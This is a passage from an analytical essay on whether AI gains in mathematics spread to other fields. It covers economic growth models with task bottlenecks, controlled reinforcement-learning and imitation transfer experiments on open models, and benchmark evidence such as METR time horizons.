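They set σ at 0.3, based partly on spending on computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income going to computers rose only to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have kept shifting their spending toward it as it got cheaper. They bought vastly more computing but spent a smaller share of income on it, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

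Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the United States would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. This is evidence against the idea that ever-better AI mathematicians will transform the economy by themselves.

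The historical data behind these numbers are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated at various dates, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They also calculated the effect of AI becoming infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks while nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. Making everything software now does free and unlimited would add about 2 percent to output with σ at 0.5, and less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would add 18 percent.

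Those figures assume that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If everyone freed from cognitive work could fill in equally well on all the other tasks, the formula for mobile workers gives a gain of nearly 80 percent. That assumption is generous, since machines already do many of those tasks, but the difference shows how much the 18 percent estimate depends on where displaced workers go.

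In one of two futures that Jones and Tonetti simulate, automation continues at the pace of the past 70 years or so, speeding up gradually as machines help to produce new ideas. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. For 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or can never do the last 3 percent.

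In the other future, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income only means the equations no longer describe anything real. But growth of 10 percent in 2040 would easily meet Ramani and Wang's test for transformative AI, even though the paper that projects it is about how weak links restrain explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti treat the two futures as extremes and expect a mixture.

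Weak links slow AI's harms less than its benefits. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains have to wait until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, whereas breaking a single link can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that is superb only at software to attack the financial system.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil doubts that AI research will soon enter a runaway cycle of speeding itself up, but he also co-wrote one of the fullest cases that AI could eventually cause explosive economic growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 percent in a year, and gives three ways it could happen.

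The most general argument for accelerating growth is that AI would turn labor into something investment can produce. A richer economy can build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do human work, higher output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce still more output and more ideas. Growth could accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. Growth then accelerates if a 1 percent increase in the other inputs raises output by more than 0.68 percent, and most economists would accept that it does.

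They also show that sufficiently cheap AI workers could cause explosive growth without any new ideas. Using a common estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and hardware prices at the time, they estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in less than a decade. Their estimate leaves out the cost of robots, so it is most convincing for work that isn't physical.

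Their remaining argument uses the same many-task model that the skeptics use. If people still do a tenth of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Even if growth then returned to normal, a 100-fold rise within about 17 years would mean growth above 30 percent a year during that period.

Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as the weakest of the three. It assumes that AI can do automated tasks in unlimited amounts, but they estimated that the world's hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They also don't know what fraction of tasks would remain unautomated. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. Someone could accept that estimate and still think this won't happen by 2040.

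Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked at the time, later built *GATE* (2025), a simulation in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of that output is invested in more computing. The tasks are complements, so the ones left to people limit the gains from automating the rest. Users can choose between two extreme assumptions: that workers move instantly to any remaining task, or that they can only ever do the one they started with. Epoch AI calls the second extremely conservative and uses the first as the default, though it says the first may overstate how quickly AI affects the economy.

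In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do depends only on computing power, not on whether anyone has the data to teach it a task. Identifying a macrophage on one laboratory's slides and interpreting a lease clause differ only in how much computing they require. The model therefore calculates what happens to the economy if enough computing makes skill spread from field to field, but it cannot show that skill will spread. It is conservative in one respect, because Epoch AI leaves out any help that AI gives to research outside AI itself.

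*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does take data into account, and its result is encouraging for optimists. It finds that when tasks are complements, automation keeps increasing and capital flows toward the tasks with the least data. Investors have a reason to work on the weakest task because improving it is worth the most. If AI made legal research free but courts stayed backlogged, anyone who could clear the backlog would make a lot of money.

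Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar complaint about Jones and Tonetti. Their model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. It has no way to direct research at a bottleneck and does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI recursively improving itself. The model's labor supply also grows only as fast as the population, and Coey would add digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build, but some growth theorists have started building them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in a review of the field, describes a 2026 model that allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

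Total growth may also be the wrong thing to argue about. Coey (2025) points out that cost disease can slow the growth of the whole economy while AI transforms large parts of it and people live much better. Free legal advice and tutoring would change many people's lives even as the rising cost of nursing homes made up a growing share of GDP.

### What the models cannot settle

The two sides use nearly the same equation, so they disagree mostly about what numbers to put in it. With a tenth of tasks left and workers free to move, output rises 27-fold when σ is 0.3, 100-fold when it is 0.5, and more than 2,000-fold when it is 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu consider values from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible. At the top of that range, the formula gives an increase of about 50 million-fold, which shows that the assumption of unlimited free work becomes very unrealistic as σ nears 1.

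Published estimates of σ vary. Jones and Tonetti cite a preferred estimate of 0.3 from an analysis of many earlier studies, and recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These measure how easily firms substitute machines for labor overall, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms also automate tasks that people used to do. The estimates include that response, so the true σ between tasks should be lower. This is a good argument for the skeptics, and it means Erdil and Besiroglu's range is probably too high.

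But σ could change. Coey doubts that estimates fitted to the past 40 years or more will hold once AI works like an employee. Substitution also gets easier with time. Drivers could not do without gasoline in the winter of 1973, but over the following decade many of them bought smaller cars.

Theory is even less help in predicting which tasks will stay hard, because economists have to assume the answer. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Robots might learn to do the wiring, but parents may want a person running the kindergarten class however good robots get. Ramani and Wang expect customers to pay a growing premium for work they want a person to do. With σ at 0.5 and mobile workers, the model allows output to rise 400-fold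 if tasks that still need people make up 5 percent of costs, but only fourfold if they make up half.

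## What training experiments show about transfer between fields

The economic models require an assumption about how quickly AI takes over new tasks. That speed depends partly on how well skills transfer between fields, which researchers can measure. They test a pretrained model in several fields, train it further in only one of them, and repeat the tests. If the model programs better after further training only on mathematics, that training must have caused the improvement.

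Nearly all the published experiments use open models, which anyone can download and train further. Most use Alibaba's Qwen models. The models range from half a billion to about a trillion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began by testing more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other fields. The training method was the best predictor of which models had improved elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains to other fields than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, whatever their size or design.

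Those models also differed in their training data, so the team ran a controlled comparison, training two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and trained the other to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

| Score, in percent | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
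|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies learned a lot of mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions got much worse at programming and at following instructions. The other copy did not get worse at anything in the table.

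To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a *transferability index*. They calculate the relative gain on each test, (after − before) ÷ before, average the gains within each group of tests, and divide:

*index = 100 × average relative gain outside mathematics ÷ average relative gain in mathematics*

A negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on the other reasoning tests and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning. The copy that imitated solutions scored 68.6 on the other reasoning tests and −41.2 on those that need little reasoning.

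The planning test accounts for nearly all of the index of 79.6, so the figure does not show that most of the skill carried over. Without that test, the same formula gives about 15. Scores on the other three reasoning tests rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 26 for mathematics. The index also becomes erratic when a model improves little at mathematics, because the formula then divides by a small number. Another copy, which imitated shorter solutions, barely improved at mathematics and had an index of 741.5.

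Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model of this size that gets only 10 percent of simple conversational questions right is probably failing to answer in the expected form. Any training that taught it to finish its answers properly would raise that score, and on some of the tests the mathematics training may have done little else. The gains in science and programming are better evidence of transfer because they started from reasonable scores.

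In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They used reinforcement learning on more than 50,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and repeated each run three times. Scores on unseen problems from the same collection rose steadily, and the models made modest gains on other mathematics tests. Their programming and science scores hardly moved at any size. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, some of the larger models got worse, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters.

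The two results don't quite contradict each other. Huan and colleagues used a newer model, and their training setup allowed answers of roughly 16,000 tokens, against 4,096 for Tan and colleagues. A model allowed longer answers can learn to work through a problem at length, which may also help with hard science questions. But if transfer grew reliably with model size, it should have appeared somewhere between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

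Transfer also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. Only the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the Qwen model probably had more to gain from learning how to present an answer.

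### Which fields gain

Mathematics could be an unusually poor field to learn from. Cheng, Hao and colleagues checked this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They trained copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will output) and questions about tables. They tested every copy in all six fields.

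Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training in almost any field, but scores in logic, simulation and tables barely rose unless the model had trained on those fields directly. Training in other fields helped with easier mathematics and programming tests but much less with hard ones, and it did almost nothing for the tests on which the models had started lowest. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. If anything, the design overstates transfer, because the team chose the version of each model that had the best average across all the tests.

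*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model scored about 97 percent on a logic test after training on logic problems, but only about 30 percent after training in most other fields. Training in other fields also brought little or no improvement on a puzzle test.

Zebra puzzles resemble mathematics in that both involve chains of strict deduction. Yet two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1 percent or less on them, while the model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six fields scored 39 percent. Reinforcement learning could teach the puzzles, but it needed puzzles to train on, so the method transferred even though skill at mathematics had not.

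Training on several fields together seems to do little harm. Models trained on a mixture of all six sets did about as well on each field's tests as models trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to choose the mixture during training, favoring fields whose adjustments to the model would also help with the others.

Amodei hopes that enough variety in training will eventually produce general skill, as it did with GPT-2. The six-field models provide a small and inconclusive test of this idea. On two broad tests outside the six fields, the 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly below a competitor trained mostly on science and mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter version matched the best competitor on one test and beat it on the other, 34 percent to 29 percent. The competitors had different training data, and a leading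 company would use far more than six fields.

Training on harder problems can make transfer worse. When the same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on a contest test rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent. But it scored 73.1 percent on a basic programming test, compared with 82.3 percent for the model trained on the mixture. A company that trains a model for research mathematics may therefore have to work to preserve its other skills.

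### Why imitation carries over less

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, examined the models from Huan and colleagues' comparison, along with smaller ones trained the same way. They wrote problems that isolate five skills: calculating, listing every possible case, following a process step by step, recalling a fact, and spotting an error. Reinforcement learning left the five skills fairly balanced, while imitation made them sharply uneven. One 4-billion-parameter model trained by imitation became about three times as good at spotting errors in mathematics but got worse at listing cases and following processes.

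Huan and colleagues found that imitation and reinforcement learning both altered about 98 percent of the model's parameters, by similar amounts, so the size of the change doesn't explain their different results. But imitation shifted the model's choice of words much further from the original, including words unrelated to the mathematics. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how readily the model used logical connectives such as "but" and "so".

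Reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has, whereas imitation also teaches it the habits of the model or person it copies. Those habits may suit some models better than others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma and a smaller Qwen model to imitate a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse in every area outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model also got worse in many areas, but it scored higher on graduate-level science than the copies trained with reinforcement learning.

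The same team worked out how reinforcement learning could help in one field and hurt in another. In their simplified account, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training problem, its chance of picking a given strategy on a new problem changes like this:

*new chance ∝ old chance × (change on the training problem)^similarity*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the chances have to be rescaled to add up to one. The *change* is the factor by which training multiplied the chance of using that strategy on the training problem. *Similarity* is how much the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap.

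Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and lists cases the other half. Training on mathematics raises its use of algebra to 90 percent, multiplying the chance of algebra by 1.8 and the chance of listing cases by 0.2. For a logic puzzle with a similarity of 0.5, the formula gives algebra 75 percent of the time and listing cases 25 percent. The model's success rate on the puzzle rises from 50 to 75 percent if only algebra works, but falls to 25 percent if only listing cases works. Similarity between two fields therefore doesn't guarantee a benefit, because a model can carry over a method that fails in the new field.

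### What pretraining already supplies

The leading explanation for the uneven results is that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities the model already has. The internet contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in careful reasoning draws out ability in those fields. It contains far fewer zebra puzzles, so the model has less ability with them to draw out.

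Cheng, Hao and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since outsiders can't inspect Qwen's pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests it more directly by also controlling the pretraining. Reinforcement learning failed to carry skills into settings that were almost absent from the pretraining data, but it succeeded reliably once those settings made up more than about 1 percent of the data.

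*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, scored by another model, raised mathematics results nearly as much as training on mathematics did. It is hard to see how chatting could teach mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Researchers have even improved Qwen's mathematics scores with random or deliberately wrong rewards, although this works much less well on other models. The 2026 paper describes transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks as asymmetric. Transfer appears to be easier from open-ended tasks to checkable ones, so training on proofs may not improve business advice much.

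Training does more than draw out existing abilities, however. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, sampling 16 answers per question each time. The trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24, as one would expect if training mainly narrows the choice of strategies. But 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. Some of these were probably rare strategies that the original model would have used if sampled more. On one difficult planning task, though, the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent.

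Good coverage of a field in pretraining doesn't guarantee a gain either. Many web pages cover medicine, yet the healthcare exam score in Huan and colleagues' comparison rose by less than three points. Many exam questions require knowing a particular fact, which a model doesn't learn by reasoning for longer.

If the explanation is broadly right, training in other fields should improve a model's legal analysis somewhat, because courts and lawyers publish so much of their reasoning. It should do almost nothing to help the model learn a laboratory's unwritten way of preparing slides. This prediction fits Ramani and Wang's point about tacit expertise better than a general claim that skills don't spread.

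### Agents and tools

The most encouraging results for optimists come from agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. The model also ran a formal test of its changes in 73 percent of attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

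Checking the result before handing it over is useful in almost any job, so this skill looks like it should spread. But the model learned from more than office tasks. Before reinforcement learning, it imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a larger model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up Kimi's working habits. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) shows that this can happen. A student model that received a stronger model's guidance on programming or science questions generally got better at mathematics without practicing any. The agent result also rests on a single training run, and the team, who work for the training-data company Surge AI, do not claim statistical significance.

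A later Surge AI experiment avoided the problem of imitation by using reinforcement learning alone (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). It trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. The model improved on all six outside tests. On a test of very large projects with a ten-hour limit, it completed five of 20, up from one. On another that includes scientific computing, hardware and media work, it solved nine of 74 tasks, up from one.

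The original model often came close to passing. On one test, the median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the checks. The trained model was better at covering every requirement and at keeping existing features working. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen conclude that it had learned to finish work rather than gained new knowledge of a field. That is plausible, and this skill would help most in fields where models already know enough to nearly succeed. The result is weaker evidence about distant fields, since all six tests take place on a computer and most involve code.

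Tools can help a model apply a skill in more fields. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models to use a code runner on mathematics problems alone. A 32-billion-parameter model's average on three broader tests, covering subjects such as physics and business, rose from 52 to 62 percent. Before this training, access to the tool had lowered the model's scores. Chemistry and geometry problems can both end in a calculation, so a model that has learned when to write a short program can do so for both.

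*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer will respond to an agent's actions. Training it only on command-line sessions raised its score on that task by 14.2 points. The same training raised its scores on software work by 11.5 points, web searches by 11.8 and calls to other tools by 5.0. The gains in these other areas appeared within the first ten training steps. That is very fast for learning something new, and it fits the idea that training draws out knowledge the model already has.

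Three smaller results are also evidence of transfer. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), agents trained on only two of eight kinds of command-line work improved at other kinds. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that training on artificial tool-use tasks added 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside agent tests, while scores in mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose slightly. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to make estimates about sports from limited evidence also made better estimates about healthcare. The same software generated both sets of scenarios, so they may have had a similar structure.

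AI agents transfer less of what they learned in training as new tasks become less like the old ones. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) tested this with families of artificial tasks. Trained agents gained 0.63 on the study's scale on unfamiliar tasks of the same general type. The gains fell to 0.24 and 0.16 when the tasks required a different kind of decision or limited how much the agent could explore. Developers can affect how much carries over. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends training agents in environments that give them more information and require more planning, and letting them reason step by step during training.

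Using office software is similar to programming in that an agent can do both with files and commands. Running a business is less similar. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026) tested coding agents in simulated companies and concluded that they "still do not generalize to complex business workflows". This was a test of finished agents, not a training experiment, and agents have improved since.

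### What the experiments leave out

Many of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the training was short, with a typical mathematics run lasting about 200 steps. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues continued two runs to 350 steps, the trend from the first 200 predicted the later mathematics scores well but was less reliable for programming and planning. Researchers therefore can't safely predict from short runs how much would carry over to other fields after much longer training.

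The tests are also narrow. Nearly all have answers a computer can check, so "outside mathematics" usually means science questions or code. None of these experiments measured whether training on proofs makes a model better at running a hospital department or persuading a jury.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run the same experiments on their best models, and may have done so, but they have published little of the data outsiders would need to tell skill transfer from direct practice. The open experiments, still the best public evidence, make it unlikely that mathematics training alone would bring a model to expert level in every field. They can't rule out much wider transfer from far larger and more varied training.

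### Transfer in people

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practice estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that the improvement carried over only partly to other shapes and sizes. More recently, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training and found little *far transfer*, meaning improvement in abilities only loosely related to the training. The apparent benefits shrank toward zero in studies that gave the comparison group some other activity.

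The human studies support the skeptics' general expectation that narrow practice has narrow effects, but people differ from models in ways that could make transfer in models either stronger or weaker. Someone who takes up chess has no untapped legal knowledge for the chess to draw out, whereas a pretrained model has been trained on a vast amount of legal text. But imitating mathematics solutions made the Qwen model worse at conversation, and chess lessons don't do that to people. The human studies also mostly test whether a few months of practice raise general mental ability. They provide little evidence about how quickly an experienced mathematician could retrain as a lawyer, which would be a closer comparison with method transfer.

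## Whether test scores rise together across fields

Controlled experiments have mostly used small open models. For the leading models, outsiders must rely on test scores, which at first seem to support the view that progress in one field spreads quickly to others. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at chemistry, programming and law exams too.

### One score for everything

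Statisticians use factor analysis to find how few underlying quantities can reproduce most of a large table of scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single quantity accounted for about 80 percent of the variation between models on a set of standard tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, needed three, which were reasoning, comprehension and the basic modeling of language. When Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on newer models in 2025, general ability was again the largest factor. The second largest, which he named "Claudiness" after the Claude models that scored highest on it, distinguished models that were good agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

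Epoch AI also combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a single ability and each test a single difficulty, and assumes that

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))*

where *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The index is a fair guide to other measurements too. Naam notes that a rise of about five points has gone with a doubling in the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

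Scores that rise together don't show that learning one subject improves another. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, each new model tends to get more computing power, more text and more paid expert material than the one before. A developer with a large budget buys mathematics problems and legal tasks in the same year, so scores in both would rise even if training on one didn't improve the other.

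The correlation still favors the optimists if developers keep improving every field at once. But it covers only fields that have tests. An index that gives each model a single score also can't show whether a model is better in some fields than in others. In November 2026, the index rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Astra (2026), though many users greatly prefer one to the other. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly observed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leapt ahead on software tasks but stayed close to trend on the broader index.

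Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows that progress on several measures has sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but says that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is harder to check.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty in human working time. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then gets six attempts at every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results:

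*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, *β* averaged about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The 50 percent chance is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

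METR's tasks nearly all involve software, so other fields may not follow the same trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by mouse or using websites were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double. The method didn't fit video, because questions about long videos were hardly more difficult than questions about short ones.

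The growth rate matters more here than the starting point. A field 50 times behind mathematics has to double between five and six times to reach today's level in mathematics. That takes just under two years at four months per doubling, but more than nine years at Tesla's pace. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, which is about as good a result as the optimists could have hoped for.

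But METR had to use the benchmarks that existed, and people build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to run and score, which are also the easiest to train on. METR pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks mostly leave out. Many of the benchmarks also lacked data on how long the tasks take people. For a high-school mathematics exam, the analyst estimated the times partly from having taken it.

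In November 2026, METR published a much larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon had been about an hour.

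### What the hours leave out

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. About a third of the main task families that Witkin could identify had public solutions, so models may have memorized some of the answers. METR had only around three successful human timings per task, mostly from people its staff knew professionally. METR paid these people by the hour, which rewards working slowly, although it added bonuses for finishing quickly.

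Some of these faults matter less than they seem to. If people dawdled by the same proportion on every task, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. At METR's latest pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so even an error of that size would barely change a forecast. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend itself, and outsiders lack the data to test for this.

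Sparse data were a more serious problem for comparing individual models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the time horizons of leading models in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. By early 2026, METR was also running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and adding or removing one task could have moved the central figure from about 14 hours to 8 or 20, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The new tasks help, but it is expensive to time how long people take to complete the long ones. Lee calculates that timing a 160-hour task once would cost at least $8,000, assuming an employed programmer would agree to spend a month on it.

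Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for inferring a particular burst of progress from the chart.

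Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. On METR's curve, with *β* at 0.6, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time is about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, that is a little over five hours, and the length it completes 95 percent of the time is under an hour. Even 95 percent may be too low for work that nobody will check.

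The most damaging criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy, and METR agrees with much of it. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and hardly any involve working with other people. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, because an employee who knows the project would be faster. When METR rated tasks for messiness in its first study, no model succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models are long out of date, but METR also found that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

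Naam estimates from AI companies' internal records that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Predictions based on Epoch AI's index were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference comes from whose work was timed, since an expert may work up to ten times faster than the people METR paid. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the predictions three or four times longer than Naam's estimates.

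Naam also finds that the 80 percent figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict. Progress looks better at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's trend but too loose to confirm it. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. If ability varies that much within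 one company's research, a single number can't describe it across the economy.

### What improved alongside mathematics

AI improved at mathematics so much faster than expected in 2026 that the year offers a rough natural experiment in whether gains in one field come with gains in others. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted it in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month. On November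 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Google has since released proofs of its own.

AI went from a high-school mathematics contest to some of the most famous open problems in the world in about 16 months. Developers were training the same models on many other things during that time, so a field that improved alongside mathematics may have had training of its own. A field that barely improved is better evidence of whether mathematical skill spreads easily, because if it did, the gains in mathematics should have improved that field too.

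AI improved enormously at programming, as METR's time horizons show, but developers train models on programming at least as hard as on mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also leads the GDPx benchmark by a wide margin, with most of its gains in science-heavy fields. Astra raised the best score on a robotics benchmark from 20 to 41 percent, which surprised anyone who took Moravec's paradox to mean that robots would not improve. That score is still far from the skill needed for a job like repairing a boiler.

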